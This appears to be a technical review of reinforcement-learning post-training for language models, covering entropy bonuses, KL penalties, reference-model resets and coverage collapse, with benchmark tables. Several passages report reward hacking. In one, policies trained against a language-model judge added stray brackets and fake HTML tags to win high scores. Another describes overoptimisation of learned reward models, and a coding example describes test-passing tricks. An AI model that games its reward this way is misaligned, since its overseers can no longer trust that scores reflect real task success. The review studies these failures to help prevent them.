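| Before training | 48.6% | 92.8% | 36.0% | 94.8% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 71.8% | 93.0% |
| DAPO | 64.4% | 91.2% | 77.2% | 92.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4% | 93.2% | 72.8% (before failure) | not reported |
| KL-Cov | 62.6% | 93.6% | 68.6% | 94.0% |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4% | 93.2% | 73.2% | 94.8% |
| GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 71.0% | 89.6% |

GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training but still reached 61.0% and 71.0% in one attempt, within three points of GRPO. The other methods' accuracy rankings did not follow their entropy either. On the 3-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the highest accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and was less accurate.

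GTPO had the lowest pass@64 scores, well below those of the untrained models. Very low entropy may therefore reduce the range of problems a model can solve even when its single-attempt accuracy does not fall. Park and colleagues similarly found that, across 15 runs with different clipping bounds, entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 but not clearly with average accuracy.

Average entropy is only weakly linked to accuracy, partly because it combines right and wrong answers. In all 12 final models, tokens in wrong answers had higher entropy on average. Suppose tokens average 0.2 nats in right answers and 0.4 in wrong ones. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, the overall average falls from 0.32 to 0.24 (weighting every answer equally), even though the average within each kind of answer hasn't changed. Cui and colleagues' models appeared to trade entropy for accuracy, but some of that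 fall in entropy may have been a result of the improvement rather than a requirement for it.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the idea that training on random rewards can improve a model by making it more confident. They agree that clipping lowers entropy in such runs, but conclude that lower entropy alone does not produce the improvement.

Methods that preserve entropy can also fail. With Clip-Cov, the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000. (The results table lists 72.8% for the earlier checkpoint, without explaining the difference.) Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. A group of responses that are all wrong has no effect on the update. Around the time of the failure, most updates had no differences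 in reward to learn from, which may be why the model never recovered. Yu and colleagues ran each method only once per model size, so the result doesn't show how often Clip-Cov fails.

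## Do entropy bonuses work for language models?

An entropy bonus can keep a language model's entropy from collapsing, but it doesn't reliably make the model more accurate. A fixed coefficient that is too weak for one dataset can be far too strong for another. Methods that adjust the coefficient during training control entropy well, but their accuracy gains over plain GRPO range from large to negligible. Simpler changes to training can achieve similar results.

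### Computing the bonus at each token

The training program computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities at every position in a sampled response, averages it over the response and adds the result to the objective with weight α:

α · (1/T) Σ H_t

Here T is the number of tokens in the response, and H_t is the entropy at position t, calculated over the whole vocabulary.

The bonus changes the logit of token i in proportion to −π_i(log π_i + H). For the earlier policy (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the changes are proportional to −0.31, +0.16 and +0.15. The bonus lowers the logit of the most likely token and raises the other two almost equally, regardless of which token leads to a correct answer.

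The entropy of the distribution over whole responses equals the expected sum of H_t, but its gradient differs from that of the usual bonus. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) derives the gradient of the whole-response entropy, which multiplies each token's ∇log π by the sum of −log π from that token to the end of the response. A token therefore gets credit for the uncertainty of the text that follows it. The usual bonus treats the sampled text as fixed and so leaves out this credit, much as a per-token KL loss leaves out each token's effect on later divergence.

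Suppose opening A leads to one fixed answer and opening B leads to eight possible answers. The per-token bonus favours using each opening half the time. Maximising the entropy of whole responses makes all nine answers equally likely, so the policy chooses B eight times out of nine. Maximising whole-response entropy also favours longer responses, because every extra uncertain token adds to the total entropy.

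### The cost of a large vocabulary

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and only one is suitable at a given position. A policy that gives this token a probability of 99% and spreads the other 1% evenly over the rest has an entropy of about 0.17 nats. The policy can gain this much entropy at every position, but the probability that a 1,000-token answer contains no stray tokens is then only 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. An even choice between two good tokens adds 0.69 nats and does no harm, but it is possible only where two good tokens exist. The answer would need about 247 such choices to gain as much entropy as it gets from allowing stray tokens at all 1,000 positions.

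The reward can keep an entropy bonus from making stray tokens more likely only if the success rate is high enough relative to the bonus coefficient α. Let S be the success rate, q the probability of a stray token at each position, and V the size of the vocabulary, and suppose that any stray token spoils the answer. In the objective E[r] + α·H(π), a small increase in q lowers the expected reward in proportion to S and raises the entropy bonus in proportion to α·ln(V/q). Both changes also scale with the length of the response, so the length cancels. If q is already 0.1%, increasing it further raises the objective whenever S is below about 18α. This threshold is 3.7% for α = 0.002, but for α = 0.1 it is above 100%, so the increase raises the objective at every possible success rate.

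As stray tokens become more common, S falls and the reward discourages them less, so entropy can rise out of control, which researchers call entropy explosion. The figures are only illustrative, because real models can recover from some stray tokens and GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the threshold.

Shen gives a more general bound. When training with a bonus has nearly converged, the expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most

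ε²/(2αC) + α(T log V − log N)

where ε is the size of the remaining gradient, C depends on the policy, T is the maximum response length and N is the number of optimal responses. Raising α reduces the first term, which is the benefit of the bonus, but increases the second, which is the bias it introduces. For T = 1,000, V = 100,000 and α = 0.002, the second term is about 23 unless N is enormous. Since the most a pass/fail reward can lose is 1, the bound then guarantees nothing. With 4 actions and 100 steps, the second term is at most 0.28. A loose bound doesn't prove that training will fail, but it does show that the theory supporting entropy bonuses in small problems gives little assurance for language models.

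Shen also ran a test with 100,000 artificial actions. An ordinary entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when only 1 or 5 were.

Good results with entropy bonuses in control tasks and video games don't carry over to language models because language models choose from far more actions. A policy that spreads 1% of its probability evenly over four alternative actions tries each one once in 400 steps on average, so it soon finds a useful one. With the same 1% spread over 100,000 tokens, it tries each one once in ten million steps. A pretrained language model also has less need of random trials because it already ranks most tokens sensibly, whereas a control network starts from random behaviour.

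### One coefficient, opposite results

In *Magistral*, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested an entropy bonus while developing Mistral's first reasoning model. With the same coefficient, the entropy of a 3-billion-parameter model fell despite the bonus when they trained it on maths alone, but exploded when they trained it on maths and code. They instead used clip-higher, which loosens PPO's upper clipping bound, because it maintained entropy on maths alone and let it decrease on maths and code. They still had to adjust the bound between 26% and 28% during the main training to keep entropy stable.

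The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on the difficulty of the training problems. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with several coefficients on an easy dataset of school maths problems and a hard one of competition problems. Increasing the coefficient improved accuracy on the hard dataset but reduced it on the easy one. With a coefficient of α = 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both, and responses became much longer. They also found that a model's initial entropy varies greatly with the base model, the training data and the sampling temperature, so a coefficient tuned for one run may not suit another.

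A coefficient can also stop working partway through a run. In one of Shen's runs with a constant coefficient, entropy was stable at first but fluctuated wildly after about step 200, while accuracy levelled off.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes both failures in one project. The first version of his search agent had no bonus, and its entropy collapsed. The next two versions had a bonus, but entropy still collapsed when the coefficient was low, and the agent produced incoherent text when it was high. He concludes that no constant coefficient can work, because the pressure towards low entropy changes during training.

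His account agrees with the more controlled tests, but a practitioner's report can't support such a general conclusion. The chapter gives no coefficients, and its entropy curves are partly interpolated between logged values. Zhang and colleagues did find a fixed coefficient that helped, raising Qwen3-8B-Base's average accuracy on four maths benchmarks from 46.0% to 48.8%.

### Entropy in place of a reference model

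If an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty in RLHF, developers would not need to run a reference model during training. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested this idea. Instead of the per-token bonus, they added an entropy term to the reward for the whole response:

r(y) − (α/|y|) log π(y)

where |y| is the length of the response. This term pays more for a response that the policy finds unlikely. If the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 0.5, the response earns an extra 0.7α, and if the mean is 0.01, it earns 4.6α. The response doesn't have to be plausible to any other model.

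SimPO, a method that learns from a fixed set of human comparisons without a reference model, can be derived from the same maximum-entropy objective by letting the coefficient depend on response length and adding a target margin between good and bad responses. Since SimPO performs well, there was reason to think the objective might also work when the policy generates its own responses.

In one experiment, researchers used a learned reward model to train Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o-mini then compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. Before reinforcement learning, the supervised models won 30% to 35% of comparisons. Models from well-tuned runs with a KL penalty won about 50% to 55%.

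At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the smaller model overoptimised the reward at every entropy coefficient. At 10⁻⁷ it did reasonably well, but it also won about half its comparisons without the bonus, so the bonus doesn't explain the improvement. The larger model never beat its supervised starting point, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. With a KL penalty, the same model did well at 10⁻⁶, a rate 20 times as high.

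The entropy term rose in runs that overoptimised and declined in runs that went well. Çağatan and Akgün take this as a sign that entropy makes reward hacking worse. But hacked responses may be less predictable, in which case the hacking would cause the higher entropy. Çağatan and Akgün also tried penalising entropy, which prevented overoptimisation in the smaller model at the higher learning rate but was unstable in the larger one. Unlike a KL penalty, neither an entropy bonus nor an entropy penalty keeps the policy near the reference model.

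SimPO may avoid the problem because its training responses come from a fixed dataset. A policy that generates its own responses can move towards responses that the reward model overrates. Çağatan and Akgün reduced PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to as little as 0.0001, but the larger model still overoptimised.

### Leaving out unlikely tokens

Shen's remedy, AEnt, calculates entropy over only the more likely tokens at each position. It discards a fraction p of the tokens, starting with the least likely, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The bonus therefore does not reward the policy for spreading probability to the discarded tokens.

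AEnt also adjusts α to keep this entropy within a chosen range, which was 0.15 to 0.24 nats in one experiment. α rises by 0.002 times the shortfall when entropy is too low and falls by 0.002 times the excess when it is too high. For example, an entropy of 0.05 nats would raise α from 0.002 to 0.0022. Upper and lower limits keep α from changing too far.

The table gives the average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for two models with 1.5 billion parameters.

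| Method | Qwen2.5-Math | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 50.3% |
| GRPO | 45.0% | 61.6% |
| GRPO with a fixed bonus | 45.2% | 62.5% |
| AEnt | 46.8% | 64.4% |

AEnt beat the fixed bonus by 1.6 points on one model and 1.9 on the other. It also reached GRPO's best score in 35 GPU-hours instead of 57 on the first model and 186 instead of 237 on the second. However, Shen chose each method's best checkpoint by its average test score and sampled only four answers per question. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, AEnt's lead over GRPO on each model is three correct answers out of 120.

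It is also unclear how much the restriction on tokens contributes. The experiments used p = 0.33 and p = 0.25. If p is the fraction of the vocabulary discarded, at least two thirds of the tokens remain. In the earlier example, a policy could spread 1% of its probability over the remaining 67,000 tokens and still have 0.167 nats of entropy, almost as much as the 0.171 nats without the restriction. The restriction would help more if the model were likely to raise the probabilities of the discarded tokens in particular.

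In a separate test, a constant coefficient with the restricted entropy gave about the same accuracy as an adaptive one, but the adaptive coefficient prevented entropy from exploding and kept responses shorter.

Shen also proves that the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy, if each context has its own logits. Learning must therefore slow as entropy approaches zero. This fits the results on Qwen2.5-Math, where GRPO stopped improving around the time its entropy neared zero, while AEnt continued to improve. But high entropy doesn't ensure a useful gradient, because a policy that produces only noise also learns nothing from the reward.

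### Aiming for a target entropy

Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, adjusts the bonus in three ways:

1. It sets a target equal to a fraction of the policy's entropy at the start of training, 40% by default.
2. After each update, it raises α by a fixed step if entropy is below the target and lowers α by the same step if entropy is above it, but never below zero.
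3. It applies the bonus only to questions that the policy usually gets wrong. If a fraction g of the sampled answers is right, the coefficient for that question is α·(0.2 − g)/0.2, or zero when g is above 0.2.

With eight answers per question, the entropy bonus gets its full coefficient on questions with no right answers and 37.5% of it on questions with one. Questions with two or more right answers get no bonus.

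The table gives single-attempt accuracy and pass@32, averaged over four maths benchmarks.

| Method | 4B, one attempt | 4B, pass@32 | 8B, one attempt | 8B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.9% | 64.0% | 46.0% | 66.0% |
| Clip-higher | 45.3% | 63.9% | 51.3% | 74.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 50.1% | 70.6% | 55.0% | 75.2% |
| AER | 51.1% | 72.5% | 55.4% | 76.0% |

AER did much better than GRPO but beat Clip-Cov, which leaves a few high-covariance tokens out of the update, by only 0.4 to 1.9 points. On the larger model, adjusting α towards a target without the difficulty rule gave 53.5% accuracy, compared with 48.8% for the tuned fixed coefficient. This comparison is the best evidence that an adaptive coefficient can improve accuracy as well as stability.

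The difficulty rule worked best in its most extreme form, which gave a bonus only to questions for which no sampled answer was right. Average accuracy rose to 55.8%. The reward contributes nothing to the update on these questions, so the bonus can encourage the policy to try something different without working against the reward. But the gain over the default is only 0.4 points, measured on the same benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used to compare the methods.

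Another approach, Ent-Adv, adds a term based on the entropy at each position to the advantage of the token sampled there. This is not an entropy bonus in the usual sense. If the added amount is a fixed number that depends only on the position, it averages out of the gradient, as a baseline does. Zhang and colleagues found that Ent-Adv reduced the smaller model's accuracy to 40.7%, below GRPO's, and hardly changed the larger model's.

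### Comparison with simpler baselines

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared an adaptive entropy bonus with many other methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The bonus applies only when entropy is below a target, and its coefficient rises or falls by a fixed step. They tried targets of 0.2 and 0.37 nats, the latter being the model's entropy before training.

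One very simple baseline was GRPO with a single update per batch, so that every update used fresh samples. Another, random omission, ignored a small random selection of the tokens with positive advantages. Jin and colleagues also proposed a method, called reweighting here, that gives all tokens with positive advantages less weight when entropy is below 0.2 and more when it is above. They argue that these tokens cause most of the entropy collapse, which agrees with Hao and colleagues' results.

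Every model was trained on maths. In the table below, the maths columns give the average score across five benchmarks, and the coding column gives accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Method | Entropy (nats) | Maths, one attempt | Maths, pass@64 | Coding, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 7.9% |
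| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% | 7.2% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 6.3% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% |
| Random omission | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% | 8.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 6.9% |

The bonus controlled entropy but had little effect on single-attempt accuracy in maths. Compared with GRPO at four updates per batch, accuracy was 0.4 points higher with the higher entropy target and 1.9 points lower with the lower one. Across the 19 trained models in the study, entropy varied by a factor of 60, while single-attempt accuracy stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%.

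With the higher target, the bonus raised pass@64 by 2.5 points over GRPO with four updates per batch. GRPO with one update per batch did slightly better, without a bonus or a target to tune. Using fresh samples for each update is therefore a simple alternative for a developer who wants the model to solve more problems when it has many attempts, although it makes less use of each batch.

Random omission matched Clip-Cov on a single attempt but scored 2.7 points lower at pass@64. Clip-Cov's choice of tokens may therefore help the model solve a wider range of problems, even though it doesn't improve single-attempt accuracy. Ent-Adv did better here than in Zhang and colleagues' tests, reaching 45.5% on a single attempt. But its entropy fell to 0.017 nats, and its pass@64 was 71.0%, slightly below GRPO with four updates.

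Keeping entropy high may have hurt coding performance. With the higher target, the model's coding accuracy was about half that of GRPO with four updates. During training, coding accuracy had a strong negative correlation with entropy (−0.89), while most of the correlations in maths were weak. A more random policy may make more mistakes in unfamiliar tasks, where the reward does not discourage them. But this was a maths model that solved only 3.6% of the coding problems before training, so the result may not apply to models that already code well.

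These results are much less favourable to adaptive bonuses than those for AER. The two studies used different models and data, and AER's difficulty rule may have helped. Zhang and colleagues also didn't report a GRPO baseline with one update per batch, whose fresher samples might have reduced AER's lead.

### Entropy and confidence

Researchers can still use an adaptive bonus to test whether a model has to lose entropy to improve. Jin and colleagues set the target at the model's original entropy and found that accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising while entropy fluctuated around that level. Accuracy ended at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for GRPO with four updates per batch. The formula from Cui and colleagues, which relates higher accuracy to lower entropy, therefore doesn't describe a trade-off that every run must make.

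A bonus may also make a model's confidence more informative. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its right answers higher average log-probabilities per token than its wrong ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap, so the model became more confident even when it was wrong. When Jin and colleagues compared entropy coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, this overconfidence decreased as the coefficient rose. A developer who uses the model's probabilities to decide which answers to trust might want a small bonus even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

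## Should the reference model stay fixed, be reset or be dropped?

The best choice depends mainly on how reliable the reward is and how long training lasts. When a program checks the answers, a short run often does about as well without a reference model. In longer runs, some developers keep the KL penalty but periodically reset the reference model to a copy of the current policy. This lets the policy keep improving, but it removes the limit on how far the policy can move from the original model.

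### The case for dropping the penalty

DAPO, Dr. GRPO and Magistral all set β to zero. Dr. GRPO argues that a rule-based checker, unlike a learned reward model, stays reliable as the policy moves. DAPO argues that a model learning to reason at length is likely to move far from its starting point anyway. Magistral reports that the policy moved far away even with a penalty, and concludes that the reference model is not worth the computing resources it needs. For a model with 32 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, a reference copy takes up 64 GB of memory, and it has to score every token the policy generates.

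A weak KL penalty often makes little difference in a short run. *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems for 500 steps, with the penalty coefficient β set to either 0.001 or zero. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 41.5% before training to 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. With the paper's own reward, which also favours answers closely tied to the question, the run with the penalty scored higher, at 54.1% compared with 53.3%. The paper gives no error bars, and differences this small could be due to chance.

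Dropping the penalty is riskier when another language model checks the responses. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared the two kinds of checker on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the true accuracy, in per cent, of two Qwen2.5 models after training.

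| Method | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the program, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one. The larger model's accuracy collapsed when it was trained with the judge and no penalty. In the runs with this setup, policies added stray brackets and made-up HTML tags that earned high scores from the judge.

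Gradient regularisation, the researchers' own method, needs no reference model. It penalises the squared size of the gradient to steer training towards policies whose reward barely changes when the weights change slightly. The researchers argue that an exploit often depends on a narrow quirk of the judge, so the reward falls steeply around it. To estimate the penalty's effect, the training program computes the gradient, shifts the weights a small distance along it, then computes the gradient again and compares the two. In one set of maths runs, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

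The method did best in all four columns, so a developer who drops the KL penalty may still want another form of regularisation. But the supporting theory assumes continuous actions, whereas tokens are discrete. The researchers also warn that the method could favour an exploit if the reward around it is flat.

### Resets in long training runs

*Scaling Up RL* argues for keeping a small KL penalty and resetting the reference model during prolonged reinforcement learning. The developers at NVIDIA, who call this approach ProRL, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems in maths, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They think the argument for dropping the penalty applies mostly to base models without supervised fine-tuning. Their starting model could already write long, coherent reasoning, so they saw more value in staying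 near it.

They first compared ways of preventing entropy collapse. Entropy dropped sharply under GRPO without a KL penalty. A KL penalty with β = 0.0001, clip-higher and an adaptive entropy bonus each reduced the drop. They combined the KL penalty with clip-higher because the adaptive bonus needed a carefully tuned target.

As training went on, the KL term sometimes dominated the loss and shrank the policy's updates. This is surprising for such a small β, but the developers' use of the k3 estimator in the loss may help explain it. If the reference model gives a sampled token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.00005, k3 is about 9,990, so the penalty on that token is about 1 even at β = 0.0001.

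The developers therefore copied the current policy into the reference model and cleared the optimiser's stored averages of past gradients whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first run without a reset, its score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. The second run used the same settings after a reset, and its validation scores kept improving.

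This is good evidence that the combined procedure can rescue a run, but it doesn't show how much the new reference model contributed, since clearing the optimiser might have helped on its own. Later stages also changed the data, the reward, the number of responses per problem and the maximum response length, so the final model's gains are even harder to attribute to resets.

### What repeated resets aim for

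The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales, and after a reset the next round does so again. If training reaches the optimum in every round, the policy after i rounds is

π_i(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(i·r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the original model. This is the optimum for a single round with a penalty of β/i. The table applies the formula to a pass/fail problem that the original model solves 1% of the time, with β = 1.

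| Rounds | Success rate | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.12 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.003 | 4.56 |

Each round moves the policy at most 0.13 nats from its reference model, yet ten rounds raise its accuracy from 1% to nearly perfect. A fixed penalty of β = 0.1 has the same optimum as the ten rounds, so any advantage of resets must come from how training reaches that optimum.

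### How the best answer can disappear while reward rises

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason why the path matters. They measure a policy by its coverage, which is the average over prompts of

1 / (probability that the policy gives a best answer)

Coverage is the average number of attempts, across prompts, needed to get a best answer. If a policy gives one 50% of the time on one prompt and 1% of the time on another, it needs 2 and 100 attempts on average, so the coverage is 51. Lower is better.

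An update can worsen coverage while raising the reward. Suppose a policy gives the best answer (reward 1) 20% of the time, a nearly perfect one (reward 0.95) 70% of the time and a bad one (reward 0) 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.865. An ordinary policy gradient changes each answer's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage. The best answer's logit therefore rises by 0.2 × 0.135 = 0.027, and the nearly perfect answer's by 0.7 × 0.085 = 0.060. After one such step, the average reward rises to 0.876, but the best answer's probability falls to 19.8%.

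The best answer's probability eventually recovers in this example, but Huang and colleagues prove that it can fall much further. For any small ε, they construct a problem on which the base model needs at most six attempts on average to give the best answer. Before REINFORCE gets within ε of the maximum reward and stays there, that answer's probability becomes exponentially small in 1/√ε. If it fell to exactly e^(−1/√ε), it would be about 1 in 22,000 for ε = 0.01 and 1 in 485 million for ε = 0.0025. The average reward still rises while the probability falls. Updates to such a rare answer are tiny, so training almost stops and recovery takes exponentially many steps.

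They call this coverage collapse. Their proof assumes exact gradients and a separate logit for each answer, so neither sampling noise nor interference between prompts causes the collapse.

A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the policy from dropping the best answer. For the policy to get within ε of the maximum reward, the penalty coefficient β has to be roughly as small as ε, and such a weak penalty does little to preserve the best answer. If the base model gives that answer one time in six, a policy that drops it and keeps the other answers in the same proportions has a reverse KL of only ln(6/5), or 0.18 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.0018.

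The pull back towards the base model also grows slowly. The penalty in effect adds β·log(π_ref/π) to an answer's reward. At β = 0.01, an answer has to become 22,000 times rarer than in the base model before this term adds 0.1. A strong penalty would protect the answer earlier, but it would also keep the policy too close to the base model to reach a high reward.

The result shows that such problems exist, but not that they are common. They can't occur on a single prompt with a pass/fail reward, because the average reward is then the probability of a right answer, so coverage improves whenever the reward rises. With many prompts, shared weights could still make the model worse on some prompts as the average improves. The proof is therefore most relevant to graded rewards, such as a reward model's scores or the share of tests that a program passes.

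### Strong penalties towards a moving reference

The remedy that Huang and colleagues analyse is approximate policy mirror descent. Mirror descent is an optimisation method in which each step balances improvement against distance from the current point. Here it works as follows:

1. Set the reference model equal to the current policy.
2. Train the policy on the reward minus a strong KL penalty towards this reference, until it is close to the optimum.
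3. Repeat from step 1.

If each round reaches its optimum exactly, the best answer can't become less likely, because the factor exp(r/β)/Z is largest for that answer. In the three-answer example, one exact round at β = 1 raises the best answer's probability from 20% to 22.2%, whereas the ordinary gradient step lowered it. After t exact rounds, the average reward falls short of the maximum by at most β·log(C)/t, where C is the base model's coverage.

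Real training only approximates each optimum, and errors can accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that nearly the same guarantee holds over T rounds if the KL divergence from each round's optimum is at most

1 / (64·C·T²·log(eT))

On most prompts, every policy along the way then gives a best answer at least half as often as the base model does.

This tolerance is extremely strict. For C = 100 and 50 rounds, it is about 0.00000001 nats, and "most prompts" means at least 77% of them. With β = 1, the reward is then guaranteed to fall short by at most about 0.11. The tolerance is a sufficient condition, so training may also succeed with larger errors.

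The proofs that an algorithm can meet the tolerance in a reasonable number of steps assume a softmax-linear policy. Each complete response has a fixed list of numerical features, its logit is a weighted sum of them, and training changes only the weights. The reward must also be a weighted sum of the same features. Under these assumptions, a version of PPO with resets and no clipping needs a number of steps that grows roughly as 1/ε³, so halving ε multiplies the number of steps by about eight instead of increasing it exponentially. A real language model changes its features during training and builds its responses token by token, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to it.

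The strong penalty matters because it keeps the policy's probabilities within a fixed factor of the reference model's, where the gradient remains informative. For rewards between −R and R, the narrowest clipping range that leaves each round's optimum unclipped is e^(−2R/β) to e^(2R/β). With R = 1, that is 0.14 to 7.4 at β = 1 and 0.82 to 1.22 at β = 10, so clipping should be tighter when the penalty is stronger. These ranges apply to probability ratios for whole responses, whereas PPO and GRPO usually clip token by token.

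Huang and colleagues say that DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL resemble their version of PPO with resets and clipping, but the resemblance is only partial. In their analysis of PPO without clipping, β is at least as large as the maximum reward, which is 1 for a pass/fail task, whereas ProRL used 0.0001. The theory favours many small, well-optimised rounds, while ProRL's rounds were long and weakly restricted. The theory therefore supports resets as developers currently use them only indirectly. Huang and colleagues demonstrated their results in a small simulation with exact gradients, not in a language-model training run.

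### The Kimi models' squared loss

Some algorithms reset the reference model without an explicit KL penalty. Huang and colleagues show that this is true of the methods behind Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2, two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These methods rearrange the formula for a round's optimal policy, as DPO does:

β·log [π*(y)/π_t(y)] = r(y) − β·log Z

where π_t is the policy at the start of the round. The Kimi algorithms train the left-hand side to match the right by minimising the squared difference between them, on responses that π_t wrote. The next round starts from the new policy, so the reference changes too.

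Z is unknown, so the Kimi K2 version replaces β·log Z with the average reward. This introduces an error, which is small when the penalty is strong. Suppose half the responses are right, with a reward of 1, and half are wrong, with a reward of 0. At β = 1, matching the average-reward target would multiply the probability of right answers by 1.65 and of wrong ones by 0.61. The probabilities would then sum to 1.13, so no policy can match the target exactly. At β = 10, the factors are 1.051 and 0.951, and the sum is 1.001.

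The proof for this algorithm uses a stronger penalty than the proof for PPO without clipping does, and the number of steps grows slightly faster, as 1/ε^3.5. But each round's loss is convex under the softmax-linear assumption, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. The analysed version uses plain gradient descent instead of Kimi K2's optimiser, and it estimates the average reward from separate responses.

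### Resets with a learned reward

The clearest experimental comparison of fixed and moving reference models comes from RLHF. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trained four models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large reward model in place of human judges. Resets of the reference model came after a fixed number of gradient steps. The table shows how often the reward model preferred each model's summary to a reference summary.

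| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets improved three of the four models by 8 to 16 points, and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with resets beat the 2.8-billion-parameter one without them. Neither weaker fixed penalties nor the decaying β described earlier matched resets on the smaller Pythia model. A weaker penalty can have the same optimum as resets, so this suggests that the path of training matters.

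The researchers offer an explanation other than coverage collapse. After each reset, the gradient grew and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. They conclude that resets act as indirect gradient regularisation, provided each round continues well past the point where the reward stops rising. The experiment did not measure coverage, so both explanations could be partly right.

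Resets also require many more gradient steps, and they did not help on every task. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the win rates with a fixed reference model were 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With resets they were 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2%. Gradient regularisation without a reference model beat both at every size, with win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%.

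### What resets give up

A penalty towards a moving reference model limits the change in each round, but not the total. This matters when the reward has a flaw. In the earlier coding example, the original model passes the tests 1% of the time, and one pass in ten is a trick. A penalty towards the original model with β = 1 keeps tricks to about 0.3% of all responses. Ten rounds with the same β, resetting the reference to the latest model after each round, raise them to about 10%, although every round stays within 0.13 nats of its reference.

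Resets can also lock in changes that the reward doesn't test. If a policy has started to mix languages before a reset, the new reference model mixes them too, and the penalty discourages a return to the old style. During one of the NVIDIA runs, the model began to repeat its answers without ending its response, so the developers changed the reward to penalise this. A reset alone would have carried the repetition into the new reference model.

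A developer can keep a copy of the original model and periodically measure the policy's divergence from it. This takes much less compute than using the copy to score every training response. Elastic Reset, an earlier method, pulls the policy back toward the original model. At intervals, it replaces the policy with a running average of the policy's weights, then restarts the average from the original model, so the original model keeps influencing the run.

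Other designs penalize only selected tokens. This lets the policy change freely elsewhere, but the developer needs a rule for choosing which tokens should stay the same. A learned reference model can adapt during training without abrupt resets, but if it learns from the policy's own responses, it can absorb the policy's faults just as a reset does.

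## What changes when the model also takes images?

A KL penalty doesn't ensure that a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, keeps using the image. The penalty compares probabilities for the words of a response, and often only a few of those words depend on the picture. Some researchers therefore add another KL term that rewards dependence on the image, but a model can exploit that term. Removing the ordinary KL penalty improved some visual reasoning models but led to collapse in a model trained to write X-ray reports.

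### The objective with an image

A vision-language model turns an image into a set of vectors and processes them together with the text of the prompt. With x for the question and I for the image, the objective becomes

E[r] − β·KL(π(·|x, I)‖π_ref(·|x, I)) + α·H(π(·|x, I))

Both models receive the same image, and no term compares a model's output with and without it.

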